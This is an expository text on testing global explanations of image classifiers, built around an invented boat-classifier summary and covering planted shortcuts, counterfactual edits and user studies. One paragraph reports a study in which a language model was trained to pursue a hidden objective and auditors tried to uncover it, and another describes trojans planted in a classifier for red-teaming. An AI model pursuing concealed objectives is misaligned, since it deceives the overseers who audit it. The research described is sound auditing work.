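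FaCT works only for networks with B-cos layers, so it can't explain most classifiers already in use. The contributions add up exactly, but the weights change from image to image. They also change when a feature is deleted, so the score can fall by more or less than that feature's contribution. In one layer, a few features contributed to every decision, and deleting them made accuracy drop sharply. The model's accuracy depends on such features, but they don't help a reader understand how it distinguishes the classes.

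### Fitting the result on one page

Even with a good measure of importance, the analyst has to decide what to leave out. Canizales and colleagues examined how many short explanations a reader would need. They removed concepts from vocabularies of 150 to 300 and searched for two kinds of small sets with no superfluous concepts. An abductive explanation is a set that preserves the prediction when all other concepts are removed. A contrastive explanation is a set whose removal changes the prediction. For some photographs of ships, "harbour" alone preserved the prediction.

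They applied this to groups of images that a model had treated alike, such as all the trucks it failed to recognise. A single image could have hundreds of explanations, but in most groups ten or fewer explanations together covered every image. Explanations with one or two concepts generally covered more images than longer ones, and many explanations applied to only a few images each.

The method selects explanations by repeatedly adding the one that covers the most images not yet covered. Suppose that among 100 boat photographs, "hull" covers 60, "mast" covers 50 and "harbour" covers 30. "Hull" is chosen first. It already covers 45 of the "mast" photographs but only 5 of the "harbour" photographs, so "harbour" is chosen next because it adds 25 photographs, while "mast" would add only 5.

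The coverage figures are somewhat inflated because Canizales and colleagues left out images whose prediction changed before they had removed any concept. Their search also assumes that once a prediction matches the original, restoring another concept won't change it. They report evidence for this, but it may not hold for every model. High coverage also doesn't guarantee that a concept is well chosen or well named. Some explanations that covered many images were implausible, such as "fairy" and "coal", which were among the five most common for satellite images of annual crops.

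Another way to shorten the result is to group images by the concepts that mattered for each, so that a summary can give each group one line. Fel, Boutin and colleagues did this for ImageNet classes. Their groups for espresso included foam, latte art, cup handles and, most commonly, the coffee in the cup. Unlike SpRAy, this method can group cup handles wherever they appear in the image.

The page should also include the model's errors. Slice discovery searches for groups of examples, called slices, on which a model does clearly worse than average. *Context-Aware Testing* (Rauba, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, 2024) points out that every candidate slice requires a separate statistical test. Searching SAEfarer's 6,144 features, which form almost 19 million pairs, would therefore produce many false alarms, as testing a long list of concepts does. A stricter threshold reduces the false alarms but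 misses more real failures, and even a real slice may have no practical meaning.

Rauba and colleagues therefore use a language model to list a few likely failures and then test them on data. In a medical example with tabular data, one listed failure was lower accuracy for patients aged 72 or over, and the data showed a difference of 19 percentage points. The data did not support another, about patients with several illnesses. A language model would probably leave watermarks off such a list, as it would with a list of concepts. An analyst can also search all the features on half of the examples and check the most suspicious ones on the other half.

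Selecting features for coverage tends to drop those that are rare but decisive, such as a watermark on 2% of the photographs. The summary should still mention the watermark, because it may be more common in the photographs the model receives later. One could report every feature that is found in at least ten examples and whose removal changes the model's prediction for more than half of them. The summary should give both the number of examples and the percentage changed, since either figure alone can mislead, as the counterfactual frequency tables showed.

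### An example summary

This page describes the invented boat classifier.

The summary covers 1,000 photographs that version 3 of the classifier labelled "boat", out of 10,000 daytime photographs from harbour cameras. It does not cover night photographs or other classes. The four features come from one late layer, and all of them appeared in each of three autoencoder runs. Two people checked the features' names on new photographs.

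The classifier recognises boats mainly by their hulls. Water is more common in these photographs but has little effect on its own. The analysts measured each effect by removing the feature from the activations.

| Feature | Photographs with the feature | Labels changed by removing it | Average change in boat probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull | 820 | 500 (61%) | −0.48 |
| Sail or mast | 240 | 84 (35%) | −0.27 |
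| Water | 900 | 18 (2%) | −0.03 |
| Date stamp | 12 | 11 (92%) | −0.81 |

Water can partly replace a missing hull as evidence for the model's prediction. In the 760 photographs with both, removing the hull changed 62% of the predicted labels, and removing both changed 78%.

Rare but decisive: All 12 photographs with a date stamp came from one camera. Staff should check boat labels from this camera by hand.

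Of the 1,000 photographs, 70 are errors because they do not show a boat, and 24 of these show floating jetties. The analysts found the jetty group in half of the photographs and confirmed it in the other half.

Coverage: Removing one of the four features, or hull and water together, changed the label in 700 of the 1,000 photographs.

The predictions for the other 300 photographs remain unexplained, because none of these removals changed the label. On a test set with equal numbers of boats and other scenes, the four features alone gave 84% accuracy, compared with 94% for the complete classifier and 50% for guessing. Completeness is therefore 0.77, and the classifier also uses information that this page does not list.

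## Testing the summary against the model

According to the summary, the classifier recognises boats by their hulls, which is easy to believe because people do too. But even if the classifier relied on something else, such as the horizon, a faulty procedure could have produced the same summary, and readers would find it just as convincing. We could check every result against the lender's formula, but nobody has such a formula for a real network, so we can't check its summary the same way.

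*ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) describes this danger in medical imaging, where an explanation may name a clinically meaningful concept while an artefact drives the prediction. The paper audits concept scores for retinal photographs by altering parts of each image and fitting a second model to the changes in the scores. For concepts from a segmentation model, the second model explained about 85% of the variation. These scores therefore respond predictably to changes in the image, but a diagnosis may not depend on them. Concepts from a vision-language model did worse on this measure but better on some others, so which source looks better depends on the test.

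Analysts can still check a summary wherever they can measure the right answer or build it in. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the fewest resources, because if a procedure fails those, there is no reason to run the more demanding ones.

### Running the procedure on an untrained model

An untrained network has random weights and has learned nothing about boats. If the procedure produces an equally convincing summary for it, the summary of the trained network is weak evidence of what that network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, and some popular methods still produced nearly the same maps.

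For the boat classifier, the analysts would run every step, including the naming, on an untrained copy. A unit in this copy may respond to large dark shapes, and a language model shown only harbour photographs may well label it "hull". The copy may still produce some results, since random weights also react differently to bright and dark images, but its scores should be clearly lower than the trained model's.

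A narrower control keeps the trained model and replaces only the autoencoder. Klotz and colleagues used it to check several measures of autoencoder quality, including their own, which compares units with properties that people annotated in photographs. For each of the 312 properties in their bird dataset, they compare the photographs that show the property with the photographs that activate a unit. Since a property may be spread over several units, they also search for small groups of units.

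In an invented example with ten photographs, numbers 1 to 4 show a striped breast.

| Unit | Active in photographs | Precision | Recall | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| B | 3, 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| C | 1 to 7 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.63 |

The F0.5 score resembles F1 but gives precision more weight. A search for the single unit with the best F1 score would choose C, which is wrong about three photographs. The group search uses F0.5 and starts with A. It then sets aside photographs 1 and 2 and picks B, the unit that best matches the rest. Together, A and B have an F1 score of 1. The search stops when adding another unit would not raise the F1 score. In the main experiments, it also stops after three units. In one test, Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 units, and the search chose five or fewer for half of the properties.

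The search counts a property as present if any unit in the group is active. This works when different units cover different photographs, as A and B do. It works less well when the property is a striped belly and the group has one unit for stripes and another for bellies, because a plain belly would also count as a striped one.

Large dictionaries also match properties by luck. Suppose five of ten photographs show a property, and each random unit has an even chance of being active in any photograph. Each unit then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the property perfectly. A perfect match is unlikely among 128 units, but we would expect four among 4,096. Klotz and colleagues found that the score of an untrained autoencoder rose steadily over this range of sizes, so they subtract that score before comparing trained autoencoders.

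Five measures were computed for trained autoencoders, an untrained one and random activations. The table compares the untrained autoencoder with the trained ones.

| What the measure captures | Untrained autoencoder |
|---|---|
| Match between units and annotated properties | Clearly lower |
| Response of the matched units to edited photographs | Almost zero |
| Similarity of the images that activate a unit most | Little difference |
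| How well single units predict properties | Little difference for birds, lower for everyday scenes |
| Whether images with similar activations stay close together in the units | Higher than for trained autoencoders |

Random projections roughly preserve distances, which may explain why the untrained autoencoder kept similar images together so well. Whatever the cause, a high value on this last measure doesn't show that an autoencoder has learned interpretable units.

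Passing the control shows only that the result depends on training. A procedure could pass it and still report that the classifier uses the water when it actually uses the hull.

### Planting a shortcut

Researchers can test whether a procedure reports the right feature by training a model with a known shortcut. They might put a date stamp on most of the boat photographs and few of the others, train a classifier on them, then add and remove the stamp to confirm that the classifier uses it. An analyst who doesn't know about the stamp then applies the procedure. If the summary leaves out the stamp, the procedure has failed to report a feature the classifier uses.

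The researchers also need a comparison model with the same design that doesn't use the stamp. It is better to train this model with stamps on the same share of photographs with and without boats, so that the stamp carries no information about the label. A model trained without stamps might react to them unpredictably. If the analyst reports that the comparison model relies on the stamp, that is a false alarm.

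Suppose the researchers train 20 classifiers with the shortcut and 20 clean twins. The procedure reports the stamp for 18 classifiers with the shortcut and for 6 clean ones, so it misses 10% of shortcuts and raises false alarms for 30% of clean models. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 classifiers in use had such a shortcut, the procedure would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag 285, so only about 14% of its warnings would be right.

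Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran this kind of test in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted shortcuts in image classifiers and tested attribution methods, concept activation methods and methods that rank the training examples behind a prediction. None of the three worked reliably when the user did not know what to look for, especially if the shortcut was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also falsely indicated that some models relied on a shortcut.

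TCAV needs a list of concepts to test. If a benchmark includes "date stamp" in that list, it measures only whether TCAV can confirm a suspected shortcut, which is much easier than finding an unknown one.

Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in an image classifier. A trojan is a hidden response to a particular trigger, in this case a small patch, an image style or a natural object. The 16 attribution methods they tested often failed to highlight the trigger, even in images that contained it. They also tested methods that generate images to reveal what activates a class. These methods don't need a probe dataset that happens to contain the trigger, but a person still has to recognise it in the generated image.

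In a more recent test, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams investigate it. Three teams found the objective, using sparse autoencoders among other methods. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, did not. This is a realistic test of discovery, but it can't measure false alarms because the teams weren't also given a matching model without the hidden objective.

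### From planted to natural shortcuts

Success on planted shortcuts is only moderate evidence that a procedure will find natural ones. Researchers usually plant something compact, such as a patch or a tag, independently of everything else in the image. Natural shortcuts are often harder to separate from legitimate evidence. Water accompanies most boats, and a hospital's scanner may leave faint traces across the whole image. The poor results for blurred backgrounds suggest that a procedure could find every planted patch or tag and still miss a scanner's traces.

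Planted shortcuts also tend to be strong, because researchers want to be sure the model uses them. Hinns and Martens' experiment with watermarks on a growing share of zebra photographs is more informative, since it shows how common the shortcut must be before it appears in a segment table. Researchers could likewise vary the shortcut's size, visibility and correlation with real features.

The comparison can also be too pessimistic. A natural shortcut usually appears in the training data, so someone who has those data may find it more easily than a trojan, whose trigger may never occur in ordinary photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues' discovery of padding in aeroplane photographs shows that explanation methods can uncover shortcuts nobody planted, but such successes don't reveal how many others the methods missed.

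A failure to find a planted shortcut is easier to interpret than a success. If a procedure can't find a large stamp that decides most predictions, it is unlikely to find a faint scanner trace. To learn more from a success, researchers should plant shortcuts that resemble the ones they fear and hold back some types until they have finished developing the procedure. For example, they could tune it on stamps and then test it on blur or a change of colour.

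### Changing one property of an input

The analysts can check the effects in their summary even if the boat classifier has no planted shortcut. They take photographs that were not used for the summary, change one property in each, and average the resulting changes in the output.

This requires pairs of inputs that differ in only one respect. For text, people can write such pairs. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built *CEBaB* from short restaurant reviews, which people rewrote to change one of four aspects: food, service, ambiance or noise. Other people then rated the sentiment towards each aspect and the overall sentiment of the review. Researchers run a sentiment model on both versions of a review and compare the change in its output with the change that an explanation method predicts.

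Suppose editing a review to say the service was bad lowers its positive score from 0.8 to 0.3, while the same edit lowers another review's score from 0.9 to 0.8. The changes are −0.5 and −0.1, with an average of −0.3. A global summary that gives −0.3 for service describes the average correctly but is off by 0.2 for each review, so it should also report the spread.

Human edits can change more than intended. Someone who edits a review to describe worse service may also make it angrier, and the model may respond to the anger. *LIBERTy* addresses this by specifying a causal model of how the texts arise, then having a language model write both versions. In a job application, for example, changing a person's education might also change their work experience. The benchmark includes these further changes, so it measures the total effect of education. An analyst who wants the effect of education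 alone must keep work experience fixed, and the two results can differ even when both are correct.

Klotz and colleagues edited the images with a generative model. For the birds, they used a second photograph as a guide to the new property. In everyday scenes from the COCO dataset, they removed one kind of object, such as an umbrella. They did not add objects, because many would look implausible in the new scene.

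Making clean pairs took considerable work. The researchers kept 2,933 of the 3,063 bird pairs they generated, but only 2,534 of the 9,000 COCO pairs. They inspected every COCO pair they kept, and most of the rejected ones still showed part of the object. For birds, people first inspected only the pairs that a classifier flagged. When people later checked a sample of the unflagged pairs, they rejected 10.7%, so roughly a tenth of the uninspected bird pairs may be faulty.

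The test uses the units already matched to each property. When an edit replaces a plain breast with a spotted one, the units for "spotted" should switch on and those for "plain" should switch off:

$$\text{score} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

$\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the share of pairs in which the added property's units switch on, minus the share in which they switch off. $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same difference for the removed property. In 100 invented pairs, the units for "spotted" switch on in 40 and off in 5, so $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is 0.35. The units for "plain" switch on in 10 and off in 30, so $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is −0.20. The score is $\Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$, which is 0.55 here. The highest possible score is 2 for birds but only 1 for COCO, where nothing is added, so scores on the two datasets are not directly comparable.

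Pairs of images with and without an object can expose errors that matching units to annotations misses. One unit matched the annotation "sports ball", and the four images that activated it most strongly all showed tennis, but one had no visible ball. The unit may respond to tennis in general. If so, removing the ball while leaving the player and the court would not switch it off.

A unit that switches on and off at every edit would also be useless, so Klotz and colleagues checked the units for properties they had not edited. These units changed state 12% of the time for COCO and 21% for birds. They consider this low, but the rate for birds is high if the summary is meant to distinguish similar properties. Some of the changes may be correct, because the generative model can alter a bird's belly while editing its breast.

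### What the edits showed about dictionary size

For the birds, large top-k dictionaries matched the annotations well but responded poorly to the edits. For COCO, the match rose and then levelled off at about 512 to 1,024 units. The response also rose up to that point, but then declined for three of the four autoencoder types. The exception was the Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns small dictionaries nested inside larger ones. Its response improved up to 2,048 units, although its scores were lower overall.

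Chance matches in large dictionaries would explain the decline. However, the decline was much milder when Klotz and colleagues used activations from DINOv2 instead of CLIP, so the best dictionary size also depends on the model.

They also compared the two measures across all types and sizes of autoencoder trained on CLIP. For birds, autoencoders that matched the annotations better generally responded better to the edits. For COCO, the two measures were almost unrelated when several units could represent a property, and negatively related when only one could. Someone who chose an autoencoder for COCO by its match with annotations could therefore end up with one that responds poorly to the edits.

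Even if a unit responded perfectly to its property, that would confirm only that the unit represents the property. To test a claim in the boat summary, the analysts must also check whether the classifier's output changes when they edit the hull. If the hull unit switches off but the boat probability hardly changes, the summary is wrong about the unit's effect, even though the unit is named correctly.

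### Keeping and removing the top concepts

Analysts can test a ranking of concepts by rerunning the model with only the top concepts, or with those concepts removed. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses this test. Engelmann and colleagues did the same with regions of retinal images in their erase-and-restore test.

Shi and colleagues built their model on CLIP. One layer turns an image into strengths for 4,751 concepts, and another does the same for a class name. A concept's contribution to a class is the rescaled product of its two strengths, and the class's score is the sum of the five largest contributions. The complete model classified 81.74% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images correctly. Shi and colleagues then ranked the concepts separately for each image and kept or removed three of them.

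| Test | Accuracy with the top three | Accuracy with three random concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only these concepts | 79.16% | 54.91% |
| Remove these concepts | 12.87% | 47.80% |

Three random concepts already preserve 54.91%, so choosing by rank accounts for only about 24 percentage points of the 79.16%. Removing random concepts also lowers accuracy a lot, so only the further drop to 12.87% when the top-ranked concepts are removed supports the ranking. Without the random figures, a reader couldn't tell whether the ranking is good or the model works with almost any three of its active concepts.

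The comparison also depends on where the random concepts come from. Shi and colleagues drew them from the concepts that contributed positively to the prediction, and a typical image has only about ten of these. Three random draws from ten include at least one of the top three 71% of the time, so the random choices are hard to beat. If they had drawn from all 4,751 concepts, most draws would not have influenced the prediction, and almost any ranking would have looked excellent.

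A test of a summary should measure accuracy and count changed predictions, because accuracy alone can understate how much a group of concepts matters. In a variant of the model, removing a large group of concepts lowered accuracy only from 81.44% to 80.86% but changed 30.63% of the predictions. Most of these changes must have offset one another or replaced one wrong answer with another.

These results concern methods that produce a separate ranking for each image, whereas a global summary uses one list for all images. To test the boat summary, the analysts would choose the list using half of the photographs, then remove its features from the other half. For comparison, they should also remove random features that are about as common and as strong. If removing "hull" changes 61% of the labels and removing a comparable random feature changes 55%, little of the effect is specific to the hull.

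Shi and colleagues also tested whether the model's named concepts influence its predictions as they should. When they strengthened the concepts labelled as present in each image, accuracy rose from 81.74% to 87.06%. When they shuffled the labels among the concepts, accuracy was 81.08%. But the labels may have made the task too easy. In training, the labelling program looked only for concepts associated with an image's correct class. If it labelled the test images the same way, strengthening those concepts also gave the model information about the correct class.

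Some tests transfer concepts between images instead of removing them. Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026), in *Why Fake?*, found 16 concepts in a detector of manipulated faces. They split each image's activations into a neutral part and the strengths of these concepts, then combined one image's neutral part with another's concept strengths. In 87.34% of cases, the detector's prediction for the combination matched its prediction for the image that supplied the concept strengths. They also corrected 99.8% of the detector's mistakes by adding or removing chosen concepts.

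These results are hard to interpret without a comparison, because the detector has only two possible answers. If 80% of the images were fake and Vanian and colleagues paired them at random, two images would have the same label 68% of the time, so their predictions could often match even if the transplant did nothing. About 25 directions captured more than 90% of the variation in that layer, so 16 arbitrary directions from this space might also transfer much of the information. Transplanting random directions between images with different predictions would be a stricter test. Corrections need a similar control, because a large enough push along any of many directions might change the prediction from real to fake or back.

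### Repeating the analysis

A summary that passes these tests once may have passed partly by chance. Autoencoders trained with different seeds can share fewer than half of their units, so the analysts should repeat the whole procedure with new seeds. They should also vary the probe data and the layer.

The repeats should compare the lines of the summary instead of individual units. If removing the hull changes 58 to 63% of the labels in five runs, that line is stable, even if a different unit, or two units, correspond to the hull each time. If the figure is about 60% in four runs and 20% in the fifth, the summary should report the range and the analysts should look for the cause. Retraining the boat classifier would not test the summary's stability, because the new classifier may actually rely on other features.

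The effect of a rare feature is hard to measure because few images contain it. Removing the date stamp changed 11 of 12 labels (92%), but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to almost 100%. A new set of 1,000 boat photographs might contain no stamps. Repeating the test on them could not show the stamp's effect, and the analysts would have to collect more photographs from that camera or add stamps by hand.

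Lists of concepts written by a language model also vary. Shi and colleagues used the same prompts to generate five lists for CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. On average, two lists shared 48% of their combined distinct concepts, counting those with similar meanings as the same. If both lists are equally long, about 65% of each list has a counterpart in the other. A concept may therefore be missing from a summary only because the language model did not generate it.

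Agreement between repeats doesn't prove the result is right. If every run blacks out regions in the same way, they can all have the same missingness bias. Changing the method as well as the seed helps, for example by removing the hull from the photographs in one run and from the activations in another.

### When tests of faithfulness disagree

Even careful tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show this in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* with a model that has four features. Its score is 20 when all four are present. Removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on which feature it is. They compare three explanations, each of which gives every feature an importance, and apply three tests:

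- Infidelity compares each importance with the measured drop and averages the squared errors. Lower is better.
- Sufficiency keeps only the two features ranked highest and measures how far the score falls. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness removes these two features and measures how far the score falls. Higher is better.

| Importance of features 1 to 4 | Two highest | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
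|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different explanation does best on each test, as the bold figures show, and none of the measurements contains an error. The top explanation perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but features 1 and 2 score only 1 by themselves, because feature 1 depends on features 3 and 4. Removing features 3 and 4 therefore lowers the score by 19.

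Shanklin and colleagues study explanations of single predictions, but averaging them doesn't remove the problem. If a model behaved like this for every photograph in a dataset, the averages would disagree in the same way.

Tests of whether an explanation is faithful to the model can disagree because each test requires three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. The word "faithful" doesn't settle these choices. A list that contains "hull" and "mast" could mean that the prediction depends on these features or that they are enough to produce it. Analysts have to decide which they mean before anyone can judge whether the list is accurate.

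For the boat summary, each kind of claim therefore needs its own test:

| Claim | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Removing the hull lowers the boat probability by 0.48 on average | Remove hulls from new photographs and compare the average change with −0.48 |
| The classifier depends on hulls | Remove hulls and compare the changed labels with those for random features |
| Four features give 84% accuracy | Keep only these features on new photographs and measure accuracy |
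| Water has little effect on its own | Change the water, leave the rest alone and check that the output stays nearly the same |

Failing one of these tests is evidence only against the claim it checks. A low sufficiency score would contradict a claim that the four features fully account for the classifier, but not this summary, which gives their completeness as 0.77.

The purpose of an explanation also affects the choice. In the United States, a lender that rejects an application must state the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, which uses a form of Shapley values to select these reasons. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

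The Shapley method divides the 4 points equally, so each of the two interacting factors gets 2. A notice with room for two reasons would then name late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the two named factors. If the credit-use figure were a mistake in the file, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Removing one factor at a time seems the better test here, because the notice should help people find errors.

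The same test would miss both factors if either one alone could add the 4 points, just as it can miss the hull and the water in the boat classifier.

Because the choice of test depends on the claim, a developer could run several tests and publish only the most flattering result. Before running any tests, the analysts should write down each claim, its test and the result that would refute it. They should also report the tests that the summary fails.

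## Testing whether people can use the summary

A summary can pass all of these tests and still be of little use to its reader. A reader may learn, correctly, that removing the hull lowers the boat probability by 0.48 on average and still not know whether the classifier also responds to a canoe or an upturned dinghy. Readers may also approve of a false summary, because it can be as convincing as a true one.

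Researchers measure different things when they test explanations on people. Helpfulness ratings show whether readers like an explanation. Prediction tests, or simulatability tests, show whether readers can predict the model's output for new inputs. Task tests show whether readers can do something useful, such as finding a fault. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) also separates forward simulation, predicting the output for an input, from counterfactual simulation, predicting the output after a change to the input. An example of counterfactual simulation is predicting whether a photograph would keep the label "boat" if the boat's hull were removed.

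People can say they understand a model even when they predict its outputs poorly. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked 200 people to predict how a simulated classifier would label curves. The label depended on a peak or a valley in one short stretch of the curve. A heat map highlighted part of each curve, and the highlight overlapped the relevant stretch by 100, 85, 70 or 55%, depending on the person's group. After 20 practice curves with feedback, the four groups predicted 69.0, 62.5, 54.4 and 52.5% of 20 new labels correctly, where guessing would give 50%. In the 100% group, 59% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 55% group, whose predictions were little better than guessing, 37% still agreed.

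Even with a perfect highlight, many participants stayed near 50% accuracy. Of the 23 who predicted at least 16 of the 20 labels correctly, only 12 could name the rule, so a good prediction score doesn't guarantee full understanding. The experiment used artificial curves, and because every group saw some highlight, it can't show whether a poor explanation is worse than none.

### Predicting an image classifier

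*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) included a group without explanations. The study recruited 1,150 people online and analysed data from 723 after screening. Each person did one of three tasks, and each task had eight groups of about 30 people. Six groups saw saliency maps, each from a different method. Another saw only photographs and the classifier's predictions, and the last saw maps of what catches the eye in a photograph, which do not depend on the classifier.

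In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs, then predicted the classifier's output for seven new ones without maps. They therefore had to work out a general rule, in effect a global explanation, from local explanations. The table gives their average accuracy over the rounds.

| Task | Predictions only | Unrelated maps | Best of the six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 61.6% | 58.6% | 82.5% |
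| Two families of leaves | 75.2% | 76.7% | 85.0% |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | 59.9% | 56.1% | 60.0% |

The husky classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, and the maps showed this fairly clearly. No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect that saliency maps fail when the important regions look alike in both classes, because a map can highlight the ears without showing what about them matters. Their similarity measurements fit this idea, though the evidence comes from only three tasks. If they are right, a summary that names the property in words might help where a map doesn't.

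A standard faithfulness score did not predict which maps helped people. The relationship was weak and, if anything, negative. Colin and colleagues also conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but their evidence for this is weak because the unrelated maps slightly raised accuracy on the leaves.

### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

People who use a classifier often need to know when not to believe it. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help them tell, in 19 studies with 50 participants each. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM maps for bird species, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones.

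Another task showed participants a photograph and four maps, one for each of four unnamed species, and asked them to pick the true species. With Grad-CAM, they were right 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When asked instead which species the classifier had chosen, they were right 53.6% of the time on the photographs it had misclassified. The maps helped participants somewhat in identifying the classifier's prediction, but gave them almost no help in judging whether it was correct.

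Participants liked the explanations anyway. On average, they would have switched to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2% more accurate in low-risk uses and 10.9% in high-risk ones. They rated their own understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the task and lowered it to 3.5 when they saw their scores.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that people's ratings of vague qualities are unreliable, and that HIVE misrepresents how prototype models work. These models compare parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. Kim, Meister and colleagues had simplified the explanations because the full versions overwhelmed people in pilot studies (one model was a tree with 511 decision points). This criticism weakens the results for prototypes more than those for Grad-CAM. HIVE also leaves out global explanations of already trained models, so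 its results apply only indirectly to the boat summary.

### Finding faults from groups of errors

Slice discovery tools collect examples on which a model does badly, but a person has to say what the examples have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) checked whether people get this right. They trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs and ran two tools, Domino and PlaneSpot, on its results for five objects. For comparison, they made groups of randomly chosen errors.

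Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of 20 photographs and described where they thought the model failed, such as on "broccoli on pizza". The researchers then looked for photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was more than 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that object. They could check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

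| Source of the group | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant, although participants found the groups from both tools easier to describe than random errors. How well a description fitted its group also didn't indicate whether it was correct. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on the two tools.

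This is probably because the tools look for groups with many errors. Suppose a model detects 90 of 100 giraffes behind fences, and a tool puts the ten the model missed into one group. Anyone who looks at that group will blame the fence, although the model usually detects giraffes behind fences. People also interpret the same group differently. Three participants saw each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the tools' groups. This is why the analysts who made the boat summary checked the jetty group on the other half of their photographs.

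### Newer studies of concepts

Researchers have since tested concepts as well as saliency maps, but they often test only whether people recognise the concepts. A person can recognise water in every picture without knowing whether it affects the label. In a study for *ConEx*, 58 participants matched highlighted concepts with candidates and described them in a word or two. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues had 38 volunteers rate how interpretable features were.

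Some recent studies ask participants to predict a model's output. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants classified 20 texts from each of two datasets, then saw a model's concepts for each text and predicted the model's output. The researchers chose texts on which every method they compared was 80 to 90% accurate, so a participant who ignored the concepts and classified every text correctly would have predicted the output correctly 80 to 90% of the time. The concepts' contributions to each class could also reveal the model's output. *VisionLogic* (2025) avoids this second problem because participants study explanations first and later predict from images alone.

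These studies don't change the overall conclusion much. The test in which people used CRAFT's global concepts to predict a model's output is still more informative, and its results were mixed.

### What ratings can establish

A language model can turn a list of concepts into fluent prose, which makes ratings of the text harder to interpret. *LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025) starts from the five channels of an image network that contribute most to its prediction for one photograph. A language model names each channel from images that activate it, explains how the channel's pattern appears in the photograph, and combines the explanations into a paragraph. Twenty-one volunteers rated the texts for eight photographs.

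Readers agreed in 75% of their answers that the final paragraph helped them understand the prediction. They agreed in only 33% that it was more helpful than the separate descriptions, and disagreed in another 33%, which suggests that it added little. Readers also got lost on the less important concepts. They agreed that the description matched the highlighted area in 85% of answers for the most important concept, but in only 52 to 58% for the other four. Dropping some of those four might make the text clearer.

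The ratings can't show that the text is true. For a photograph of a cheeseburger, the map for a channel that usually responded to wooden sticks highlighted French fries. The language model wrote that fries look like sticks and often come with cheeseburgers. A reader who knows about food can agree with that without learning whether the network would still answer "cheeseburger" if the fries were gone. Nobody in the study had to predict the network's output, and no second group rated a false text, which might also have scored 75%.

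### A test with three groups

The analysts can test the boat summary on 150 people, assigning 50 at random to each group. All three groups study the same 20 photographs with the classifier's labels:

- The examples group gets nothing else.
- The summary group also reads the true summary.
- The wrong-summary group reads a false one of the same length and layout, in which hull and water have swapped figures and a harmless flag replaces the date stamp.

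Without the false summary, the analysts couldn't tell whether the content helped or whether having something to read made people pay more attention. Groups of 50 are a reasonable start, since Baer and colleagues calculated that this size gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 percentage points.

Every participant then sees 40 new photographs, predicts whether the classifier will label each one "boat", and states a confidence between 50% (a guess) and 100%. The classifier should be wrong on about half of them, or participants could do well just by saying whether they see a boat. The analysts should also include many rare cases, such as date stamps on empty water or hulls on trailers. Participants may keep the summary during the test because it is the same for every photograph. Colin and colleagues removed their saliency maps during the test because a map of one photograph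 can reveal the classifier's label for it.

Finally, the two groups with a summary rate its helpfulness from 1 to 5. Here are invented averages per participant:

| Group | Helpfulness | Correct, 24 ordinary photographs | Correct, 16 rare cases | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | – | 19 | 7 | 65% | 70% |
| True summary | 4.1 | 20 | 12 | 80% | 82% |
| Wrong summary | 4.1 | 17 | 5 | 55% | 81% |

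The true summary raises accuracy by 15 percentage points compared with the examples, and the wrong one lowers it by 10, even though the two summaries receive equally good ratings. Five of the six additional correct answers in the summary group come from rare cases, so a test with only ordinary photographs would have missed most of the benefit.

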